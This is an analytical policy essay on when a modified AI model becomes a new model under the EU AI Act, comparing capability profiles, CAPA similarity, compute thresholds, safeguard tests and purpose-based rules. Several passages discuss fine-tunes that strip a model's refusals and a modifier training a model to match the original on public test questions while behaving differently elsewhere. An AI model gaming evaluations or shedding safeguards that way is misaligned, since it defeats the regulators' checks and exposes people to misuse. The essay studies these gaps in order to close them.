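The other method compares what the two models answer to each question. If both models are good, they will often agree simply because both are right, so a fair comparison has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a score that does this for multiple-choice questions. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

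CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would coincide. They coincide when both pick the right answer, or when both pick the same wrong one. If a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies and every question has n options,

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (n − 1)

Suppose the base model and the modified model each get 80% of four-option questions right and give the same answer to 90% of all the questions. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653. CAPA is then (0.900 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than unrelated models would show, and a negative score means less. Pacchiardi and colleagues would treat the modified model as new if the score fell below a threshold.

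The correction matters most for strong models. If both models were 95% accurate, chance agreement would be about 90.3%, and the same 90% observed agreement would give a CAPA of roughly −0.03. The two models would look unrelated even though they disagreed on only one question in ten.

The full form of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Observed agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random according to those probabilities. This can give a low score to two nearly identical models, as a base model and a light modification usually are. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 80% on every question and divides the rest evenly among three wrong options. It agrees with itself 65.3% of the time, which is exactly the chance level, so its CAPA score against itself is 0. Real models are more confident about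 some questions than others and would score higher, but a regulator could not assume that an unmodified model scores 1. The regulator could first measure the base model against itself, or use the simpler version of CAPA, which considers only each model's chosen answer. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, the simpler version is less predictive of how models behave in other uses.

The evidence for CAPA comes from research by Goel and colleagues on whether AI models can reliably supervise other AI models. They had nine models mark the answers of 39 others and found that the markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. They also found that a model learns more from another model's answers when the two differ more. Similarity measured on test questions therefore gives some information about how models interact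 elsewhere, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues find it promising. In their survey of 130 models, however, Goel and colleagues compared each model only with those of other developers, to prevent distillation and continued training from distorting the trend. That was sensible for their purpose, but a regulator of modifications would be interested in the pairs they left out, those from the same developer.

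### Why the two methods can disagree

A capability profile depends on how many questions a model gets right at each level of difficulty, not on which ones. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions at level 4 correctly, but opposite halves. The distance between their profiles is zero, yet they never give the same answer, and with four options per question their CAPA score is −0.5.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of them at level 4. The base model gets 800 right, including 20 of the 50. The modified model gives identical answers except that it gets 10 more of the level 4 questions right. Its success rate at level 4 rises from 40% to 60%, so its score moves from below 4 to above it. But the models agree on 99% of the questions, and their CAPA score is about 0.97.

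The choice between profiles and CAPA depends on which changes should matter. Profiles detect broad changes in ability, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend them because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. CAPA detects narrow changes if the questions cover the right subject. To detect every narrow change with CAPA, a regulator would need a huge collection of benchmarks, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider impractical.

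This preference is reasonable for deciding whether two models are the same product, but it is more awkward for assessing risk. The authors do not want a model to count as new if it has only become better at a few specific tasks, and a model that had been taught one dangerous skill and nothing else would fit that description. None of the four domains measures knowledge of a subject such as chemistry, and the authors accept a small loss of sensitivity in return for a shorter list.

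### Finding cheap predictors by experiment

Testing every modified model would be a lot of work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a shortcut. The regulator would run experiments on the most popular kinds of modification and find out which cheap measures predict the change in behaviour. The candidates range from cost and compute to how far the weights moved. The answer may differ by method, since low-rank adaptation costs less than updating every weight. The authors propose five steps:

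1. Choose the measures that describe a given kind of modification.
2. Design experiments that vary those measures systematically.
3. Run the experiments on a set of models.
4. Measure how far each modified model's capability profile is from the original's.
5. If one measure or a combination of them predicts that distance well enough, set a threshold for it that matches the threshold for profiles.

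They illustrate the protocol with quantisation. An experimenter would round the weights of three small, older models (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B) to 8, 6 and 4 bits, run ADeLe before and after rounding, and check whether the number of bits predicts the distance.

The Commission's one-third test amounts to the fifth step of the protocol without the other four. A third of the original compute may predict behavioural change well for some kinds of modification, but nobody appears to have published the experiments that would show it. Nobody seems to have carried out the full protocol since the study came out, though several groups have worked on parts of the problem.

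*What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) tested something close to the "size of update" measure. It compared how much a weight update shifts a model's next-token predictions with the shift from a random change of the same size. The combined update from thousands of training steps could have no more effect than a random one, and a common low-precision way of storing the weights during training reduced the effect by up to sevenfold. Two updates of the same size can therefore alter behaviour by very different amounts, so a regulator who relied on size would also need to know how the modifier had trained the model. The paper measured next-token predictions, though, and update size might track capability scores more closely.

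Quantisation is a hard case for this approach. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) is encouraging, since an order shared between models would help a regulator predict which scores fall first. But in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), two ways of rounding a fine-tuned model to 4 bits had opposite effects on a preference for pandas that the model had picked up, even though both preserved over 99% of the fine-tuning's change to the weights.

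The training data may be a better guide to risk than the size of the update. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) introduces a method for predicting unintended behaviour from the data before any fine-tuning. In one test, it predicted that a model would express a preference for pandas 23.2% of the time after fine-tuning, and the actual figure was 63.4%. Keyword searches of the same data found nothing. On a different model, the prediction took 708 seconds on a single chip, compared with 7,371 seconds for fine-tuning. A method that predicts the direction of a change but gets its size badly wrong could help a regulator choose which modifications to test, but it couldn't replace the test.

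Any measure that came through the protocol would still inherit the limits of capability profiles, because the profiles are what it learns to predict.

### When a model only stops refusing

The 100-example run in the first section might leave a model's reasoning ability unchanged but make it willing to answer requests it used to refuse. All four scores could stay the same, giving a distance of zero. Any threshold low enough to include this model would include every model, even an unmodified one. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding a propensity profile, but leave it for future work.

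CAPA has the same blind spot. The CAPA paper recommends using only the probabilities a model gives to the option labels (such as A, B and C) and rescaling them to add up to 100%. Suppose the base model is 99% likely to refuse a dangerous multiple-choice question, with the remaining 1% mostly on option B. After rescaling, the model appears to have confidently answered B. A modified model that answers B with near certainty would look almost identical. The procedure would therefore discard the refusal even if the regulator tested on dangerous questions.

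One remedy would be to count refusal as an extra option. This is simple, but CAPA's chance formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, which would not hold for a model that habitually refuses. The test would also still be multiple-choice, whereas people make dangerous requests in ordinary language. Goel and colleagues leave free-text answers as an open problem, partly because scores for them are sensitive to style.

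Three of the four researchers who wrote the study have since begun work on propensities, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the premise that more of a capability is always better, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Each question therefore has an ideal band for the propensity. A model in the middle of the band is almost certain to succeed, one at the edge succeeds about half the time, and one far outside it fails. This suits refusal well, because the band for a request to help with a weapon would be at the cautious end and the band for a cooking question at the other.

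The evidence so far does not yet provide a usable test of modifications. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four traits: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They did not measure refusal of dangerous requests. They shifted the traits in 12 models by changing the instructions, not the weights, and for most models and traits their measurements followed the instructions closely. Adding propensities to capabilities only slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. The gain was 0.019 on unfamiliar benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and too small to distinguish from chance on familiar ones.

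If the method is extended to cover refusal, a regulator could add a fifth score to the profile, but would have to decide how much a change in refusal counts relative to a change in the other abilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues score propensities from about −3 to +3, so a model that went from cautious to compliant might move by 4 points, nearly six times the distance in the mathematics example. Whether losing the habit of refusing should count six times as much as the gain in mathematics, or sixty times, is a judgement about harm that can't be made from the scores alone.

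A regulator could also skip the general profile and measure the particular behaviour that matters. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of advising urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A change like that is easy to measure and understand, but only for someone who knew to look for it. Dedicated tests for dangerous behaviour, which are a separate proposal, take this approach further.

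In fairness, the paper addresses when a modified model is a distinct model, and explicitly sets aside when one becomes a systemic risk. But under the AI Act, whether the model is distinct determines who has duties regarding systemic risk. If the profiles show no change, the modifier isn't a provider, and no one has to assess how the missing refusals have affected the risk.

### Who would run the tests, and when

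Pacchiardi and colleagues don't say who should do the testing. The modifier is the natural candidate, since it has the modified model and wants to know its own legal position. If the base model is open-weight, the modifier has that too and can run the same questions through both. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, the developer holds both sets of weights and is better placed to compare them. The customer may see only the answers, without the probabilities, which is enough for a capability profile but not for the full version of CAPA.

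Reusing test results was expected to save effort, because Burden and colleagues had proposed the same profiles for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose a compute criterion for that decision too. Developers therefore do not need to produce a profile for it, so a modifier will usually have to test the original model as well as its own version.

Burden and colleagues call the work "moderately burdensome". The computing required is modest. If each of the 16,000 questions took 1,000 tokens, testing a 7-billion-parameter model and its modified version would use about 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOP. That is more than 40 times the compute of the 100-example fine-tune, but only about 80 minutes on a single A100 at 30% utilisation. Models that write out long chains of reasoning could take many times longer. The larger burden is probably skilled labour, because Burden and colleagues want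 fixed settings, no human help during the test, checks for leaked questions, and tests with reworded questions to see whether the scores hold up. A hobbyist is unlikely to manage all of this.

Another disadvantage is that testing requires a finished model, and by then it may be too late to collect the records of training data that a provider needs. The test also has to be repeated, because, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out, testing one version of a fine-tuned model doesn't describe the next version, even if the recipe is the same. The paper compares this with medical devices in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with the device. A manufacturer that follows the plan and meets its criteria needs no new application. Modifiers who retrain every week could have a similar arrangement, with the test and the limit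 fixed in advance and duties beginning only when a version exceeds the limit.

A rule based on the change in behaviour would first need a threshold for how much change counts. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that threshold to policymakers. They say choosing it requires data on how many modified models each option would catch, which they did not have. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still lists the degree of change that creates a new general-purpose model as an open question.

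Measuring behaviour has an advantage for enforcement because anyone with the weights of both the original and the modified model can rerun the test years later, whereas a regulator can check compute only through invoices and logs. This gives some protection against a modifier who wants its model to look unchanged, but not much if the questions are public, because the modifier could train the model to answer those questions as the original does and behave differently elsewhere. Burden and colleagues recommend updating the questions regularly and restricting access to them, which means the regulator, or a testing body it trusts, would have to keep some questions secret and run that part of the test itself.

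## The case for testing safeguards and dangerous capabilities

A small modification can remove a model's refusals without changing its general abilities. A regulator concerned about this could test whether a modification weakened the safeguards or added a dangerous skill, and base the modifier's duties on the results. The amount of compute would be at most evidence of these changes. Removing the refusals would bring duties even if it took two minutes of training, whereas months of training that only improved the model's Icelandic would not.

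Assessing the risk of a modified model takes two kinds of test. A safeguard test measures how often the model helps with requests it should refuse. A dangerous-capability test measures how useful that help would be, for instance by checking whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in real software. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre have proposed a "dual-trigger" framework for systemic risk that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, although they say the benchmarks are still in development.

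Aviation regulators already treat modifications this way, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, for which it must test how the change affects the safety of the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and an extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. Williams and colleagues have sketched a comparable procedure for AI models.

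### Three questions and two duties

The procedure consists of three questions about a modification.

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If they don't, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, duties apply.
3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, duties apply.

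The first question keeps the regime narrow, because Williams and colleagues want duties on modifiers to reinforce the existing rules without extending them to more models. The second covers anyone who disables protections that the original developer added to meet its own obligations. Developers' terms of use usually forbid this, but a regulator can't enforce a private contract, so Williams and colleagues want regulators to be able to act directly.

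The third question is a fallback for modifications that leave the safeguards alone. Regulators could list conditions that give a modifier reason to suspect a problem: an explicit warning from the original developer that this kind of modification could be dangerous, a marked gain over the original model on tasks used in high-risk domains, or the use of a substantial amount of compute.

Modifiers covered by the second or third question would have to register with the authority, saying which model they modified, how they changed it and what they intend to do with it. They would also have to show either that the modification hasn't raised risk to an unacceptable level or that they have dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. To show the former, they could rely on the original model's safety case if the modification doesn't materially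 change it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption if the original developer has shown that its model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. People could then freely alter a weak model's refusals. This makes sense, because a model that can't provide useful information about weapons does little harm by answering questions about them.

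The paper partly recognises a problem with the first question, noting that a less advanced model could, in theory, become unacceptably risky if a modifier improved it enough. But if the rules cover only the most powerful models, a modifier who starts from a small one never reaches the third question, however dangerous the result. Distillation makes this a practical concern.

Another gap appears when several people modify a model in turn. If one person removes the model's refusals and uploads the result, a second person who fine-tunes that version hasn't altered any safeguards, because there were none left. The second person would have duties only under the backstop. A regulator could close this gap by comparing every version with the last one that had a valid safety case.

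The paper doesn't recommend imposing these duties yet. It proposes that governments first issue voluntary guidance, then require original developers to plan for modifications, and meanwhile watch for harm from modified models. Verified examples of such harm were surprisingly scarce when the paper was written, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular modification. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for frequent, limited harms such as fake images, but less so for rare catastrophes, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

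### Compute as a warning sign

Williams and colleagues suggest keeping a compute condition but setting it very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the rules. If that threshold were the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk, the limit for modifiers would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Using that much compute would take about 560,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or about $1.1 million at $2 an hour.

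They call that limit very high, but it is lower than the Commission's one-third threshold for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. For a base model that took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, the one-third threshold allows the modifier about 170 times as much compute. The limit is also the same for every base model, although the Commission wanted one that scales with model size. Such a strict limit is tolerable because compute is only one of several signs of unacceptable risk, and a modifier who exceeds the limit can still meet the second duty by showing that the risk is acceptable.

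Even this limit would miss a small training run that removes a model's refusals, so Williams and colleagues rely on the second question for such cases. They admit that the link between heavy compute and large gains in capability needs more research.

They chose this mixture after comparing 15 possible criteria. A good criterion, they say, should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not apply to too many people. No candidate meets all four requirements. Some concern the modifier's size or how the model is released, which are separate arguments. The table shows seven that describe the modification or its results.

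| Criterion | Available before training? | Catches a small run that removes refusals? | Weakness noted by Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Yes | No | A modifier can stop just below the limit |
| Amount of training data | Yes | No | Misses modifications other than fine-tuning |
| Type of data, such as material on biological weapons | Yes | Only if the data are of a listed type | Hard to separate from general biology |
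| Whether safety features changed | Only if the change is planned | Yes | Ignores the extent of the change |
| Gain on benchmarks or new tasks | No | No | Requires tests of the modified model |
| Whether the original safety case still holds | No | Yes | Requires tests of the modified model |
| Compute-equivalent gain | No | No | Difficult to measure and interpret |

A compute-equivalent gain is the extra training compute that the original model would have needed to improve as much as the modification improved it. If a fine-tune that uses little compute raises a benchmark score as much as doubling the original training compute would have, the gain is twofold. The gain measures the modification's effect in units of compute, whereas the one-third test counts the compute the modifier used.

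The criteria that a modifier can check before training mostly miss the removal of refusals, and those that catch it can usually be applied only to a finished model. Williams and colleagues therefore combine both kinds, but they don't say how many lost refusals would be significant. "High-risk domain" also needs a careful definition, because medicine is high-risk in the ordinary sense, yet a hospital that improves a model's diagnoses hasn't made it more useful to a terrorist.

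### Sharing the testing between developer and modifier

Original developers and modifiers each know things the other doesn't. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who studies operations management, propose "federated compliance", in which both parties test the model and share the results. They wrote during the European Commission's consultation on its guidelines, so they address the draft version of the one-third test.

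They would keep the compute test and add a second one. A modifier who uses less than a third of the original compute would still have to do a consequence scan, a structured look at who the modification might harm and how. The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to detect they are. A modifier would become a provider if it reaches the compute threshold or if a technically informed scan indicates major risks, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary.

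In their examples, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no concern, but fine-tuning on hate speech or altering the weights responsible for refusal would make the modifier a provider. They expect reinforcement learning from human ratings to generally count as a substantial modification, and they treat distillation as creating a new model. They also apply the scan to changes that leave the weights unchanged. A model that looks up documents in an ordinary company archive would pass, but one connected to a nuclear regulator's files probably would not.

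Hacker and Holweg considered presuming that every fine-tune is substantial until tests prove otherwise. They found this approach the most faithful to a risk-based law but too burdensome for firms that lack testing skills. The scan takes less work because it relies on judgement, but for the same reason two honest firms could scan the same modification and reach different conclusions.

Under their definition of a substantial change, a large increase in a single relevant risk is enough in principle. But they make an exception for a modification that reduces several kinds of risk and increases one, as long as the reductions are the ones most relevant to the system's intended purpose. Suppose a firm makes a medical model more accurate and less biased but weakens its refusals on biological weapons. The exception would cover this modification because the improvements fit the model's intended purpose,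 even though that purpose wouldn't stop someone from using the model to seek help with a weapon. The definition would need to drop the exception for severe misuse.

They also want a middle course between full provider duties and none. Firms that make substantial modifications would do a proportionate risk evaluation before release. Firms that make minor ones would do the consequence scan, keep records, and remain liable for harm under ordinary civil law.

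Hacker and Holweg recommend that modifiers who test run the same tests on the original model and then on the modified one, and analyse the differences. Their example is a chatbot that decides who is eligible for car insurance. The original model's provider is ultimately responsible if that model already discriminates, while the modifier is responsible if the discrimination appears only after fine-tuning. If both contribute, they may be jointly liable.

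This method gives a less clear answer for dangerous knowledge. If the original model refused every request about a pathogen and the modified model answered them all, the comparison would suggest that the modifier is responsible, even though the knowledge came from the original developer's training. Hacker and Holweg partly account for this by noting that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse.

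Comparing a modified model with the original requires an authentic copy of the original. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference versions, and a voluntary register where modifiers record the main features of their changes. If a developer didn't deposit its model, a court could presume that the original was at fault until the developer showed otherwise, possibly by giving evidence confidentially to a neutral third party. That presumption would need new legislation. Modifiers would have no comparable incentive to use the register.

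Small firms that adapt ready-made models would have a lighter route, consisting of a consequence scan, adherence to an established code of conduct and documentation from templates, but their liability for harm would stay the same. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026.

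### When developers retest their own models

Companies that build the most advanced models face the same question each time they update one, and several have published frameworks specifying when they will test for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares eight companies. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which all release open-weight models.

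Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 (version 2.2) called for a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. A model met this condition if its gain on automated tests in risky domains was equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate what the improvements added. If a leading developer with full access to its own models could not reliably estimate how much capability fine-tuning added, a regulator would struggle to do it for thousands of outsiders. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

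OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered small updates and distilled models only if their capabilities rose unexpectedly and significantly. It also covered major changes in deployment that made earlier safety reports inapplicable, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. Under that rule, the developer has to reconsider the risks before it gives modifiers access, while it can still decide not to.

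*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code, has a similar rule for models with systemic risk. Providers who sign it agree to update their safety report when they have reason to think their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities or propensities. If a provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. As in the GovAI proposal, the duty to reassess depends on whether the safety argument still holds, regardless of how many FLOP the training used.

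The code makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and create no new risk scenarios, and the provider must not know of any difference in its safeguards likely to raise the risk. A fine-tune that only removed refusals would meet the benchmark condition but fail the safeguards condition.

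The exception exempts the provider from the code's requirement to bring in independent external evaluators, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes a similar exemption from publishing summaries of safety reports. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging". The exception would help outsiders much less than developers. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, usually only a provider of both models has the information needed to show that they are similarly safe.

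The code leaves room for interpretation, and providers were still discussing how to apply it a year after publication. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the signatories and the Commission's AI Office went over specific safety measures on 17 July 2026.

### Testing after the work is done

The modifier pays for training before the modified model is tested, so a failed test could waste the whole investment. This matters most for long, expensive runs, but the modifier can test the model at intervals during those runs and stop if a dangerous skill appears. Failing a test after a two-minute run wastes almost nothing.

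The timing of testing also affects harm, so testing should be finished before release. A modified model can usually do little damage while it is still on the modifier's own computer, but if it is tested after publication, the regulator can only learn about a model that has already spread. Under the GovAI procedure, a modifier could satisfy the second duty by confining the model, which works only if the modifier hasn't published it. The procedure would need a rule that testing comes before release, as the code of practice already has for deliberate changes.

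The modifier may also lack the original safety case. Williams and colleagues accept that modifiers often know little about how the original developer built the model and may have access to it only through an online service. They suggest the law could require original developers to share the relevant documents. Developers will have good reason to withhold some of them, because a detailed account of how testers extracted information about pathogens is itself hazardous.

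A modifier doesn't always need a full safety case. Williams and colleagues propose that original developers build "buffers" into their safety cases, meaning a margin that allows for likely modifications, and tell modifiers when they would exceed it. A developer might find by experiment that a model stays safe enough after ordinary fine-tuning on up to a certain amount of data, and publish that amount. The limit could well be in tokens or FLOP, but it would come from tests on that particular model and could exclude data that weaken the model's refusals.

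Hacker and Holweg's comparison needs even less information, only access to the original and modified models. It can show that the modified model is more compliant, but not whether the original was acceptable.

### What a modifier knows

"Knowingly" is hard to enforce. A person who trains a model on requests for weapons and publishes it as "uncensored" leaves plenty of evidence that they acted knowingly. But a firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer records may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Williams and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used datasets had that effect. The second question doesn't cover such a firm, because it hasn't acted intentionally or knowingly.

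This could reward firms for not testing. A firm that tests its model and finds that it refuses less often now knows about the problem and has duties, while a competitor that never tests does not. The third question, whether the modifier had reason to believe that the risk was unacceptable, is meant to help because a regulator can judge it from outside. If the original developer warned that further training might weaken the safeguards, the competitor can hardly claim that the risk was unexpected.

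But developers have an incentive to put such a warning on every model to protect themselves. Every modifier of a regulated model would then have reason to believe there was a risk, and the backstop would apply to nearly all of them. A short standard safeguard test would be better. Any modifier of a regulated model who planned to release it would run the same questions before and after training, and a fall in refusals beyond a set limit would count as knowledge of the risk. The test would cost little for a typical language model. It would not detect every subtle change, but modifiers would no longer benefit from not checking.

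Hacker and Holweg largely avoid the problem, because their scan covers possible consequences and doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A regulator can criticise a careless scan more easily than it can prove what someone was thinking, but it still has to decide how much foresight to expect from a hobbyist.

### Scarce testers and weak tests

Few evaluators are qualified to test for dangerous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, which adds that authorities can't easily compare or reuse results without agreed methods. Even for the most advanced models, the code of practice excuses a provider that can't find an external evaluator after reasonable efforts. Williams and colleagues worry that if more firms had to produce safety cases, there would be too few experts and regulators would have less time to check each case.

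Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025, many of them modified versions of others. If one in a thousand needed expert review, there would be about 900 reviews. The scheme is manageable only if regulated base models are few and most modifiers can use the exemption, a developer's published buffer or a cheap standard test. Experts could then concentrate on models that have lost their refusals and come from a base with dangerous capabilities.

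Finding nothing in a test is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the result depends on how hard the tester tried. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and all fail. The tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%. If the true rate is 1%, someone else who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A more skilled attacker may have a higher success rate, and a modifier testing its own product has little reason to look for the best attack.

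Rules can set a minimum testing effort. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what providers should give external evaluators under the code of practice, including access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Testing that version prevents refusals from hiding a dangerous capability. Comparing the original and modified models also helps, because a mediocre tester who puts the same effort into both will often detect a difference even if the measured rates are too low.

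The exemption for harmless base models depends the most on the tester's effort. The original developer has to prove a negative, that its model cannot pose an unacceptable risk, and every later modifier relies on the result. If the developer's testers missed something, thousands of people could remove the safeguards from a dangerous model without telling anyone. A sensible regulator would demand the most thorough testing for this exemption, ask for an independent check, and withdraw the exemption when better testing methods appear.

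## The case for looking at purpose, release and developer size

A company that rejects job applicants with an unmodified chatbot uses no training compute and weakens no safeguards, but it could do more harm than a firm that spends months training a model to write poetry. Some people conclude from such comparisons that harm comes from use, so a modifier's duties should depend on what the modified model is for and who can get hold of it. Some of them would also consider the modifier's size.

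### Substantial modification

Much of the AI Act already sets duties according to purpose. Besides general-purpose models, the Act regulates AI systems, which are products built around a model, including their prompts, filters and user interface. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which either act as safety components in regulated products or serve listed purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

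Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes the provider of a new system, which needs its own assessment. Someone who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk also becomes its provider. Neither rule mentions compute, and a new prompt, a missing filter or a different use could be enough to trigger one of them, even if the weights stay the same.

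*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses it to decide promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, since the purpose, the data and the functions are all new. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the latest year of applications, which could shift its accuracy slightly between demographic groups. It might lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets rejected without changing any weights. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

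In each case the answer depends heavily on what the original assessment anticipated, so vendors have a strategic choice about how broadly to write it. If a vendor's assessment covers yearly retraining and every grade of job, its customers can retrain the model each year and use it for any grade without a new assessment. If the assessment covers one narrow use, customers have to pay for reassessment for any other use. A modifier trying to avoid the duty would look for the broadest phrase in the vendor's documents. A regulator would therefore ask for the original assessment, the list of planned changes and a log of what has changed since.

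There is no enforcement record to show how well this works. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products.

### Systems that change repeatedly

In the CERRE paper, published in June 2026 while the Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, Daniel Schnurr suggests that the guidelines combine general criteria, a catalogue of the kinds of change that can affect risk, and examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. The criteria would cover new functions that bring new risks and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. The catalogue would include fine-tuning and distillation, but also added tools, reconfigured filters and changes in human oversight. Numerical thresholds could help where feasible, provided they don't favour one technology over another.

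Schnurr would generally leave routine updates outside the regime, because fear of a new assessment might stop firms from improving their products. As a possible safeguard, he suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Suppose each monthly retraining lowers a hiring tool's accuracy for older applicants by half a percentage point. Each update looks minor, but after a year accuracy for that group has fallen by six points. The one-third test has no equivalent check for a series of modifications by different firms. Schnurr's proposal is only a sketch that sets no interval between checks, and he says regulators should weigh it against the extra work.

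Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. The presumption in favour of routine updates would suit companies that constantly update their products, but the backstop would not especially suit them.

In a harder case from the paper, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its model as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, since the first planned its change and the second changed nothing.

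### What counts as the intended purpose

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), a system's intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as shown in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Under the draft, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider excludes them. Another firm's summary on Mondaq describes intended purpose as a decisive indicator. A system can be classified as high-risk even if nobody has used it for a high-risk purpose, and having a person review its output doesn't change the classification. The Commission would also assess linked systems together, so that a provider can't escape the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

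This approach is easy to administer. A regulator can read a website and a manual without examining the model, and the modifier can work out its own position before training starts. But the modifier writes most of the evidence. A firm that has fine-tuned a model on thousands of CVs could call it a writing assistant and forbid its use in recruitment. To test that description, a regulator would need to see the training data and the customer list as well.

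The exclusion also helps the firm if a customer ignores it and uses the product for hiring, because the customer then becomes the provider. The original provider must normally help the new one by supplying technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps an exception for an original provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in a manual can therefore pass the duties to a customer who knows much less about the model, and remove the customer's right to help under that rule.

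A provider can also avoid the rules by describing its product as an aid to human judgement. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, and the provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies. Under the draft, a system that points a recruiter to relevant information could qualify, but one that recommends a candidate would not. A national authority can overrule the provider, but only if it learns of the product.

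### A model with many purposes

All of this assumes that a product has a set purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single one. Its provider has never assessed it for a particular use, so there is no baseline for judging a change. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Some personnel staff begin using it to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates. It is unclear whether the company has turned the assistant into a hiring system. If it has, so have many other employers. Software agents, which plan and act with little supervision, make this harder because they might enter a high-risk area while pursuing a broader goal that nobody connected with that area.

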